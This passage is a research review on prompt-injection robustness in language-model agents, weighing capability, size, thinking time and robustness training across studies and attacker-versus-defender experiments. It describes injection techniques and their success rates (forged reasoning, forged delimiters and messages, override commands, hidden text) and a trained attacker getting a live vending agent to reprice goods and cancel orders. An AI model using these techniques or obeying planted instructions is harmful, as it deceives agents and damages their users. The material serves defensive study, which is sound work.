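For the Arena competition, Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's success rate per attempt with its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The correlation was weak and negative (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), so attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 30% of the time.

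With only 13 models, though, the test had little chance of detecting a correlation unless it was strong. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, and only a value beyond about ±0.55 would have been statistically significant. The result is compatible with both a strong protective effect of capability and no effect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond and both ran with thinking on, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of the gap arises because Kimi cannot read images, so it could not attempt the scenarios with a computer screen. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

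Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Only Haiku ran with thinking on, so if thinking helps models resist injection, Haiku's gap with the other two would have been wider under equal conditions. But three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and Anthropic may not have given all three the same robustness training.

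Successive releases can differ by more than that. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, since at most 369 of the attacks were included because they had already worked on it. But even if all of those had worked again, about 36% of the rest would still have succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro was more robust to these attacks, but Google had changed both its capability and its training.

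Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models as command-line agents. They wrote 56 injections, such as a note asking the agent to add a stranger's login key to a project, and planted them in the files and program output of 40 software tasks. All the models used the same harness, which allowed one command per turn. An LLM judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did, and automatic checks looked for effects such as an altered file. By the LLM judge's count, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%.

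The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, was again weak and negative (r = −0.28). The plot of this correlation shows only 16 of the 19 models and leaves out GPT-5. That omission matters because GPT-5 shared the best score on the tasks without attacks (92.5%), yet attacks succeeded against it 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Based on GPT-5's runs, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it often treated injected instructions as prerequisites of the user's task. It carried them out along with the rest of the work and finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

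Greater competence may explain some of GPT-5's higher rate compared with GPT-5-Nano. The automatic checks found effects of the injection in 25.8% of GPT-5's runs, nearly the share the judge flagged. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, the checks found effects in 16.2% of runs, while the judge flagged 29.9%. This gap suggests that weak agents often start following an injection but fail to finish. But the judge also counts partial obedience, so failure to finish does not alone explain GPT-5-Nano's low rate. GPT-5 either obeyed more readily or got far enough into its tasks to encounter more of the injections.

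GPT-5.4, a later release, completed the same number of attack-free tasks as GPT-5, but the judge flagged only 12.6% of its runs. We would expect this result if OpenAI's training, rather than greater capability, had lowered the failure rate. However, the automatic checks show a smaller improvement, from 25.8% to 19.6%, and 40 tasks may be too few to reveal a difference in capability.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a spending limit that cut many of the model's runs short, so it is not a sign of robustness. A ranking of models from one harness also may not hold in another. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked in their own harness on agents running in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, only 102 of 456 worked again.

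### Size within one family

Models of different sizes from one family usually share much of their training data and method, so comparing them removes some of the differences between developers. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such pairs of open-weight models, and the larger model did better in two and worse in the third.

Larger models did much worse in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each model chose which of two documents better answered a search query. The researchers then added an injection to the document the model had not chosen, and counted the attack as a success if the model switched. One injection told the model to pick that document, and the other redefined what makes a document relevant. The table gives attack success rates, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

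| Test | Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | Llama 3 | 29.9% (3B) | 22.0% (8B) |
| Command-line tasks | Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12B) | 13.8% (27B) |
| Command-line tasks | Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B) | 25.7% (32B) |
| Ranking, direct command | Gemma 3 | 61.2% (4B) | 99.1% (27B) |
| Ranking, direct command | Qwen3 | 99.6% (1.7B) | 95.9% (32B) |
| Ranking, redefined relevance | Gemma 3 | 38.2% (4B) | 71.0% (27B) |
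| Ranking, redefined relevance | Qwen3 | 3.3% (1.7B) | 95.4% (32B) |

Whether larger models do better depends on the task. The larger Gemma models did better at the command line but worse at ranking. The effect of size also changes direction within a model family. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the redefined criterion 75.3% of the time, far more often than the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

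The smallest Gemma model shows how incompetence can look like robustness. This one-billion-parameter model switched documents only 15.6% of the time when an injection told it to. But even without an attack, it ranked documents much worse than a simple keyword search, so an injection had little judgement to corrupt. This doesn't explain Qwen3 1.7B, which ranked better than keyword search and still ignored the injection that redefined the ranking criterion almost every time. Applying a new criterion is harder than obeying a command to pick a document, and the larger models may have been better at it.

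These results are evidence against the idea that larger models are automatically better at judging whose instructions to follow. They are weaker evidence against the capability-deficit hypothesis, because all the models in the table are far less capable than frontier models. A model may learn to follow complicated instructions before it learns to distinguish instructions by their source, in which case the attack success rate would rise with capability and then fall.

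Attack success rates (ASR) often differ more between model families than between sizes. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same 480 prompts. Among the Qwen models that got at least 90% of the attack-free prompts right, ASR was 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% at 14 billion, a gap that chance could explain. The Llama model was equally accurate without attacks, but its ASR was 27.1%. The 14-billion-parameter model ran with compressed weights, which may have changed its behaviour.

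*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) reports a more striking reversal, but it deserves less weight. Dorzhiev planted text on objects that a simulated robot reads through its camera. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed all three injections in every run, while Llama 3 8B always resisted one of them. Each injection ran 100 times, but with random sampling turned off, so the runs are close to repetitions of one observation. The comparison is based on three texts and one model of each size.

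### Thinking time

Researchers can vary thinking time without changing the model, which makes it the easiest of these variables to isolate. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did so in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model answered a factual question from a web page in which they had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In others, it did arithmetic while the attacker controlled a marked span of text that the model was told to ignore. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attack success rate generally fell as the models thought for longer, in many cases towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, though both had received OpenAI's ordinary safety training.

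However, more thinking did not close the loopholes that attackers found in ambiguous policies. On some tasks, a little extra thinking helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needs some computation to carry out the attacker's request.

Zaremba and colleagues also list four conditions for a safe response. The model must be able to divide its context into separate parts, such as instructions and data. Clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say their results bear only on the last condition. A structural flaw would undermine the first, but in the arithmetic tasks, markers already largely separated the attacker's text from the rest of the context. The web page task is therefore more relevant to prompt injection.

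Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar effect in open-weight models. They forced the models to stop thinking after a set number of tokens, or to continue if they stopped early. QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, ignored about 35% of planted instructions after 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% after 16,000, the largest budget. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to longer thinking helping the model apply a line in their prompt that told it not to follow instructions in the data. The 35% starting point is also unusually low for a reasoning model, since a 100-token limit may cut it off in mid-thought.

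The reasoning showed the opposite trend from the final answer. For another model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained none of the injected material fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. A longer chain of reasoning gives that material more chances to appear, just as repeated attempts give an attack more chances to succeed. This is harmless if the model mentions an injection only to reject it, but an agent that calls tools while it reasons could act on the injection before it reaches its final decision.

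Thinking changes both what a model decides and when it decides. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured the share of variation in agents' compliance that was already fixed when they read the injection. Turning thinking on lowered that share by 0.24 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46), while changing only the random sampling settings had almost no effect. This shows that thinking moves part of the decision into the reasoning, but not that it improves the decision.

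The benefit of longer thinking may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain the pattern. The paper's explanation is that thinking helps most when the attacked material resembles the training data. If that holds for prompt injection, longer thinking will amplify the effect of robustness training but cannot replace it.

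*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted short, irrelevant thoughts directly into reasoning models' reasoning and found that larger models recovered less well. An attacker who controls only an email cannot normally write into a model's reasoning, but this is another case in which larger models were not better at judging what to disregard.

### What size adds to robustness training

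Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied model size and robustness training separately. They took models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and turned them into classifiers that decide, for instance, whether an email is spam. They then had an attacker search for a string of tokens that would reverse the answer. They attacked only examples that the model had already classified correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences in robustness.

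Without robustness training, larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a fiftyfold increase in size within the same family made attacks more successful. With robustness training, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computing power to become equally robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefit of size depended on the kind of jailbreak. Neither study tested agents on planted instructions.

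The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is a comparison in INFUSE. Nguyen and colleagues tested two Llama models, and versions of them given MetaSecAlign's training to ignore injected instructions, on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

| Model | Before robustness training | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

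The larger model was slightly worse than the smaller one before the training and slightly better after it. Either gap could be due to chance, but both models' failure rates fell by far too much for chance to explain. The pattern matches Howe and colleagues' result that larger models learn more from the same examples, and it fits a training deficit better than a pure capability deficit. However, the comparison covers only fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search broke MetaSecAlign almost every time, so the training may have taught both models to resist little beyond familiar injections.

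### A floor or a slow decline

Even a clean series of models would leave a problem of curve fitting. Suppose that researchers test four models with capabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some scale, and measure failure rates of 8%, 4.5%, 2.75% and 1.875%. These numbers are invented. They fit exactly a curve with a floor of 1%:

failure rate = 1% + 7%/*x*

where *x* is capability. But a power law with no floor, drawn through the first and last points, is almost as good:

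failure rate = 8% × *x*^(−0.70)

| Capability | With a 1% floor | Power law | Expected failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 32 or 32 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.9% | 18 or 20 |
| 4 | 2.75% | 3.0% | 11 or 12 |
| 8 | 1.875% | 1.875% | 7.5 or 7.5 |
| 64 | 1.1% | 0.44% | 4.4 or 1.8 |

With 400 trials per model, chance typically moves a count of 18 failures by about four in either direction, so researchers couldn't distinguish it from 20. They would need more than 10,000 trials on each model to separate the two curves at capabilities 2 and 4. The curves differ much more at capability 64, where one predicts about 22 failures in 2,000 trials and the other about nine. That many trials would give researchers roughly a 90% chance of rejecting the wrong curve, but they would need 2,000 independent scenarios and a model eight times as capable as any they had tested. Nguyen and colleagues'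 tasks and attacks could be combined in up to 2,240 ways, but those combinations aren't independent because they reuse the same 40 tasks.

Capability has no natural unit, and the shape of a failure-rate curve depends on the scale used for it. The same failure rates may seem to flatten when plotted against exam scores and to keep falling when plotted against the logarithm of parameters. The scale changes the shape of the curve but not whether the rate eventually approaches zero, so a bend in a published graph is poor evidence that the rate will level off above zero unless the researchers chose the scale and the type of curve to fit in advance.

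Grading errors can also produce a floor unrelated to the models. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, even a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time. In a check against human labels, the judge in INFUSE flagged 9 of 117 runs that people considered unaffected by the injection and missed 24 of 60 in which people thought the agent had complied. That sample included extra cases on which different judges disagreed, so the error rates over the whole study are probably lower. Measuring a floor of 1% would still require error rates far below 1%.

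Refuting a specific floor on the failure rate is much easier than showing that any floor exists. In the invented data, 11 failures in 400 trials at capability 4 give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 4.9%, which rules out a floor of 5% for this attacker, whichever curve is right.

### A controlled series

Existing data show that longer thinking makes a model follow some fixed injections less often when the prompt stays the same. Robustness training also reduces how often the same underlying model follows them, by a large factor. The data do not isolate the effect of general capability, because the comparisons that vary it also vary the training, the developer or both. They also cannot show that failure rates have a floor.

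A controlled experiment would use one model family with at least five sizes, all trained on the same data. The experimenter would make two copies of each model, give only one of them robustness training, and test both with thinking off and on. The same attacker would adapt to each copy separately with the same budget. To avoid mistaking incompetence for robustness, the experimenter would first test each model on the attacker's action as a direct user request, and keep only the scenarios in which every model can carry it out.

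"The same robustness training" would need a definition. If every model is trained on the same number of examples, Howe and colleagues' results suggest that larger models will gain more. If every model is trained with the same amount of computation, larger models will be trained on fewer examples and may gain less. The choice between these comparisons could therefore determine whether larger models appear to gain more or less, so the series should include both.

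If failures among the untrained copies fell steeply with capability, that would support a capability deficit, and differences in training would have hidden the effect in existing comparisons. If only the trained copies improved, that would support a training deficit. If the trained copies also stopped improving while their failure rate was still well above the judge's error rate, a structural flaw would become more likely, though the experimenter would still have to rule out overly narrow training data as the cause.

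Researchers could already run a smaller version by applying MetaSecAlign's method to more sizes of Llama and attacking each resulting model with an adaptive search. This would extend Nguyen and colleagues' pair into a series, but the series would not reach the capability of the best commercial models, where the hypotheses' predictions differ most. Only the developers of those models can make copies that differ only in robustness training.

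## Stronger attackers against stronger defenders

A controlled series with one fixed attacker would show how capability and training affect a defender's resistance, but not how safe the next generation of agents will be, because attackers will have newer models too. Writing a good injection takes much the same understanding as resisting one. The attacker has to know what a genuine tool result looks like, what the agent expects to do next and which request would seem out of place.

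A test with a fixed attacker measures the change from A(*a*₁, *d*₁) to A(*a*₁, *d*₂), where A(*a*, *d*) is the success rate of attacker *a* against defender *d*. Users will face a stronger attacker as well, so the rate that matters to them is A(*a*₂, *d*₂), which may be higher or lower than A(*a*₁, *d*₁).

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 as attackers against GPT-5, using the same search procedure. Switching the attacker from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 raised the success rate from 2.8% to 4.5% when each injection could be tailored to one task, and from 0.4% to 4.7% when a single wording had to work across many tasks. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5's greater willingness to write attacks rather than greater skill, because GPT-5-mini refused more often.

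### Sixteen agents and a hundred harmless goals

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the attacker and the defender together. Each of their 100 scenarios gives the defending model tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking, but the user's task needs only tools from the first. The attacker can insert text into the last tool result of that task, and wins if the model's next turn calls one particular tool from the second field with almost exactly the right arguments. Calling the right tool with the wrong arguments earns partial credit, so the attacker's search can refine attempts that partly succeed.

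The attacker was a group of sixteen agents in eight teams of two. Each team started with a suggested strategy from a library that the researchers had built by attacking an older Gemini model. The agents tested drafts on the defender, compared scores on a leaderboard and left notes for each other on a shared whiteboard. Each agent could run 20 tests, so each scenario allowed at most 320 queries, and the search stopped at the first success. The defenders reasoned at length before acting, but the attackers could not see that reasoning. For the Gemini models, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards that normally run outside the model.

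They chose harmless goals to separate two reasons why an attack might fail. On a benchmark such as AgentDojo, where the goals are openly malicious,

Pr(attack succeeds) = Pr(model follows the injection) × Pr(it goes through with the harm, given that it follows)

With a harmless goal, the second factor is close to 1, and the result shows whether the model obeys text from a stranger.

One objection is that this makes the test too easy for attackers. Developers train their models mainly against harmful actions, and a model may be less careful with harmless ones, so the success rates could greatly overstate the danger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. However, their experiment tested only single steps, and completing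 a chain is harder. If an attacker had an independent 34% chance of success at each of three steps, the whole chain would succeed about 4% of the time.

In another of their results, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave way to attacks by the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in about 89% of the harmless scenarios but in only 6 of 80 from AgentDojo. This gap can't be attributed to the goals alone, because the AgentDojo attacker had 25 queries instead of 150 and the model had its outside safeguards on. Running the same scenarios with harmful goals would show how much the goals matter. Until then, the harmless scenarios are the better test of the hypotheses, which concern whose instructions a model follows, but they are a poor estimate of how often real attacks would do damage.

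### Three readings of one table

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each defender resisted every attempt. The limit was 150 queries in the first four columns of figures and the full 320 in the last.

| Defender | Attacked by 3.6 Flash | By 3.7 Flash | By 3.8 Flash | By 4 Argon | By 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
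| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three Flash models' 300 searches against Gemini 4 Argon succeeded when the attacker had no access to Argon's reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues gave 3.8 Flash access to that reasoning, it broke 8 of the 100 scenarios. Someone who tested Argon only against the Flash models, without that access, might conclude that Google had solved prompt injection.

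When Argon was both attacker and defender, it resisted in 87 scenarios at 150 queries and in 66 at the full budget. The attack broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170, so the chance of a query breaking an unbroken scenario rose by about three quarters. The agents may have spent their early queries on the strategies in the library before they began to build on each other's drafts. Because the success rate was still rising when the queries ran out, the fraction of scenarios that resist this attacker is at most about 66%, and probably lower.

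The third reading compares results along the diagonal, where each Gemini model attacks itself. Kurakin and colleagues stress that every defender did much worse once Argon was the attacker, and they suggest that more capable models may stay vulnerable because attacks improve along with them. If attackers gained more from each generation than defenders did, resistance along the diagonal would fall. Resistance was 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. Defenders made almost all of their gain in one step, from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash, and there is no clear trend after that. If the models were equally resistant, chance would produce a difference like the dip from 82% to 73% about one time in eight. The diagonal might look different at the full budget of 320 queries, but those results cover only Argon's attacks.

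Products that stay on an older model are more vulnerable than tests of models attacking themselves suggest. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted its own attacks in 73% of scenarios, but resisted Argon's in only 34%.

The table also helps separate capability from training. Against the same attacker, 3.6 Flash resisted 17% of the time and 3.7 Flash resisted 79% of the time. Yet 3.7 Flash was no better at attacking, since the seven defenders resisted each model 42.1% of the time on average. If a general gain in ability had made 3.7 Flash a better defender, it would probably have become a better attacker too. The open-weight models show the same mismatch. As attackers, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about as well as 3.8 Flash, and Kimi and GLM even broke about 3% of scenarios on Argon. As defenders, all three resisted the Flash attackers only 3% to 9% of the time, while 3.8 Flash resisted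 them 73% to 77% of the time. Both comparisons favour a training deficit over a capability deficit, though attacking and defending may draw on general ability in different ways.

### One laboratory and one strong attacker

With 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92% for the 87% result and about 56% to 75% for the 66% result. Results may also vary between runs. For 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues report resistance of 11% in one place and 17% in another. Gemini models also wrote the tools and scenarios. Google doesn't say how much robustness training each model received, so the effects of training and capability can't be separated in the improvement down each column.

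The evidence that attacker strength matters comes mostly from one model, Argon. The three Flash attackers and the three open-weight ones performed similarly, and only Argon stood apart. From its transcripts, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that Argon consulted the leaderboard more, made the attacker's call look like something the user's task required, and phrased its requests to avoid suspicion. They also compared five attackers on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Argon scored 87.4% and the others between 22.3% and 54.4%, and higher scores mostly went with more successful injections. With only five models, one of them far ahead, this is weak evidence that general hacking skill is the deciding factor.

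### GPT-Red against people

In a second case, OpenAI set its trained attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants succeeded in 13%.

Much of that gap comes from being able to test attacks beforehand. GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI built GPT-Red, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did much better with a tool for testing drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red, which had trained with that tool, did better still. The tool can also return information that a human contestant would not normally have, such as the probability the defender assigned to each token. Dziemian and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 received fewer human attempts in the competition than any other model.

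Two further tests were closer to real attacks. The first targeted an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices over Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the live agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The second test targeted a programming agent, and the attacker had to extract private data in ten tasks. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training specifically for attack therefore added a good deal beyond general capability, as training for defence does for defenders.

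GPT-Red did far worse against GPT-5.6, where only 0.05% of its direct injections succeeded. On the Arena scenarios, its success rate fell from 84% against GPT-5.1 to below 4%, but OpenAI reports the first figure as a share of scenarios and the second as an average over attempts, so the real drop is smaller than it looks. More importantly, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's injections, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. These results therefore measure A(*a*₁, *d*₂). To measure A(*a*₂, *d*₂), OpenAI would have to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. That attacker might succeed more often, because in OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given version of the defender.

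### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to describe this contest with a formula. They studied jailbreaks, not prompt injection, in more than 600 pairings of an attacking and a target model. They first fine-tuned 22 open-weight attackers to remove their refusals, because safety-trained models often refuse to attack. They then ran four kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests and kept the highest success rate for each pair.

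They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam, and defined the gap between attacker and target as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

For each target, a straight line related δ to the logit of the success rate. The median line was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

An attacker that scores 80% would succeed about 71% of the time against a target that scores 60%. It would succeed about 8% of the time if the scores were reversed, and 31% if they were equal. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human attackers, whose ability stays fixed, will become ineffective as models overtake them. They also warn that more capable open-weight models will endanger systems already in use. A person who uses such a model to write attacks can improve as the models do, so the first forecast may have little bearing on real criminals.

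In this formula, the success rate depends only on the gap in capability between attackers and defenders. If both improve at the same pace, the rate stays at 31% however capable they become. On a graph that would look like a failure floor, but it would result from competition between equals and would not require a flaw in the architecture.

The diagonal of the Google table, where each model attacks itself, gives a rough check on whether the capability gap alone can predict prompt injection success. The gap there is always zero, yet the success rates at 150 queries were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Something other than the gap, most likely robustness training, must account for the differences. Panfilov and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in four early Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores, and they suspect the models' safety training was the reason.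 They also cautioned that the formula would not account for a weak model trained into a strong attacker. GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 suggests that such training can matter even for a model that was already strong.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection may require different skills. In the jailbreak study, attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than their scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters. For prompt injection, Kurakin and colleagues point to hacking skill instead. A jailbreaker has to persuade a model to do something it recognises as forbidden, while a prompt injector can succeed by making a request look like an ordinary part of the model's task.

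A later jailbreak study, *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025), looks at the ratio between the sizes of the attacker and defender models. It also handles refusals differently, using judge models to flag each message in which the attacker refuses to take part.

### If both sides improve together

Suppose that every year the best available attacker gets the same number of queries against the best available defender, on unambiguous scenarios.

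If the capability-deficit hypothesis is right, attacks should stop working even as attackers improve. Once a model reliably understands that a text comes from a stranger, clever wording can't give the stranger authority. Similarly, a competent noughts and crosses player never loses, however brilliant the opponent. If the training-deficit hypothesis is right, the success rate of attacks should fall when developers train against the current attackers and jump when someone builds a better attacker or finds a new technique. If the strong structural claim is right, the rate should stay high or recover whenever it falls, because better attackers will find working injections that weaker ones miss.

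A flat success rate would be weaker evidence for a structural flaw than it seems, because Panfilov and colleagues' formula predicts one for any evenly matched contest. A fall to nearly zero over several generations, against attackers trained for the purpose, would count heavily against a structural flaw. The results from Google's four models do not yet settle the question. The rise along the diagonal fits both the capability and training hypotheses, and the mismatch between attack and defence favours the training hypothesis. But Argon still succeeded against itself in 34% of scenarios with 320 queries, so the results do not refute the strong structural claim, at least for harmless goals.

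### What an attack costs

A success rate at a fixed number of queries doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, points out that the usual measure counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses every query allowed. It proposes discounting successes more heavily the more steps they take. But with the setting used in its experiments, the slowest success still scores 0.8 out of 1, so a large increase in effort would barely lower the score.

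It is more informative to report the cost separately:

cost per broken scenario = cost per query × queries used on all scenarios / scenarios broken

The query count must include failed searches, because the attacker has to run those too. If each failed search used all 320 queries, Kurakin and colleagues' figures imply that Argon, as the attacker, needed an average of between 77 and 231 queries to break one scenario on 3.8 Flash, and between 715 and 876 when the target was Argon itself. The success rate was 90% against 3.8 Flash and 34% against Argon, a drop by a factor of less than three, while the number of queries per broken scenario rose by a factor of between three and eleven.

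Attacking a model can take more computing power even when the success rate hardly changes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, the largest of three Qwen models took up to 20 times as much computing power to jailbreak as the smallest with one method, and 2.8 times as much with another, though the attacks succeeded about equally often on all three. A developer who looked only at success rates would miss this benefit of size, but looking only at computing power might lead them to think the larger model is safe.

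Training can also make attacks require more effort without changing the underlying model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model against injections that another LLM had refined over 240 attempts each, then reused those injections to train Qwen3.6-27B. It also changed the training objective. The earlier method, MetaSecAlign, penalises a model for straying far from the untrained model's response to an injected text, which is the behaviour the training is meant to remove. SecPO instead compares the model with the untrained model's response to the same text without the injection.

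An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per scenario broke 78.8% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on the MetaSecAlign version of Qwen and 8.8% on the SecPO version. The SecPO version did about as well as the untrained model on ordinary tasks. By the same arithmetic as before, the number of attempts per broken scenario rose from at most about 1,000 to at least 8,300. Since both versions started from the same model, this is good evidence for a training deficit. But the attacker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and Argon's attacks on the Flash models show how quickly a stronger attacker can change such a result.

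Attackers can save time by reusing injections across tasks. In the experiments with GPT-5 as the attacker, searching for an injection tailored to one task took about 0.6 hours, and searching for one that would work across many tasks took about 2.4 hours. Covering all 80 task pairs would take 48 hours with tailored injections and 2.4 hours with a reusable one, and the two methods had almost the same success rate against GPT-5. However, none of the reusable injections worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks that the search had left out.

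Defenders train a model once to resist attacks, and many people then use it. This training took Chen and colleagues 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for the Llama model and 7 hours on 8 for the larger Qwen. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, on simple text tasks such as detecting spam, the computing power needed to hold attacks to a 10% success rate grew roughly as *N*^0.6, where *N* is the number of parameters. As a share of the computing power used for pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. That is encouraging for defenders, but the attacker had the same 128 search steps throughout. Howe and colleagues also varied the attacker's computing power and, according to Panfilov and colleagues' summary, concluded that attackers gain more from computing power than defenders do.

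The hypotheses also differ on how the cost of breaking the newest model with the newest attacker should change. If prompt injection is a capability deficit, the cost should climb beyond any realistic budget as models become more capable. If it is a training deficit, the cost should climb only where developers pay for robustness training. If it is a structural flaw, the cost may rise for a while but should stay within reach of an attacker with something valuable to steal. Cost has to be measured in money or computing power, since one query by Argon may cost far more than one by a Flash model. Kurakin and colleagues' table could supply the first four points if it included costs and full-budget results along the diagonal.

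## How the most capable models fail

If the newest models fail in the same ways as older ones but less often, we can reasonably expect further improvement. If they fail in new ways, we should be less confident, because a weakness that appears with capability could also grow with it. The kind of failure is also evidence about the cause. The most capable models should fail mainly on hard judgement calls if the cause is a capability deficit, on unfamiliar material if it is a training deficit, and by mistaking who wrote a text if it is a structural flaw.

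### Old failures made rarer

Researchers can test whether a failure is old or new by taking an attack that worked on a capable model and running it on weaker ones. If the attack also works on the weaker models, the failure is an old one that persists in the capable model. If it fails on them, something about the more capable model may have created the vulnerability.

By this test, most known failures are old. When OpenAI replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on other GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. In the Arena competition, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked well on every other model. In these results, the weaker models seem to share the stronger models' failures and have many more of their own, which differs from Dziemian and colleagues' suggestion that robust and vulnerable models have "qualitatively different failure modes".

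The mix of failures can change without any new kind appearing. Suppose blunt commands work 40% of the time on an old model and forgeries work 50% of the time. Training then cuts the success rate of blunt commands a hundredfold, to 0.4%, and that of forgeries tenfold, to 5%. If attackers try both equally often, forgeries now cause more than nine in ten successful attacks. Someone who saw only the new model might think it had developed a weakness to forgeries.

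### What has outlasted the blunt command

Frontier models now seldom obey a blunt command to ignore their earlier instructions when it is used on its own, and Kurakin and colleagues say that fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Three other techniques remain more effective: text that imitates the model's own reasoning, forged message boundaries, and actions presented as a necessary step of the user's task.

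The Arena data show a smaller difference than this history suggests. An LLM labelled the strategies used in each attempt, and Dziemian and colleagues calculated each strategy's success rate.

| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Forged delimiters | 4.0% | 56,603 |
| Forged user and assistant messages | 3.7% | 56,909 |
| Explicit command to override the rules | 3.4% | 50,086 |
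| Encoded or hidden text | 3.4% | 24,829 |
| Necessary step towards the user's goal | 3.1% | 41,416 |
| Emotional manipulation | 1.6% | 1,152 |

The average for all attempts was 3.2%, so even explicit commands did slightly better. But each attempt used about four strategies, so one that combined a command with a forgery counts towards both. The figures also pool 13 models that differ widely in robustness. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about any single technique, although forged reasoning was among the three most successful strategies against both the GPT and the Claude models.

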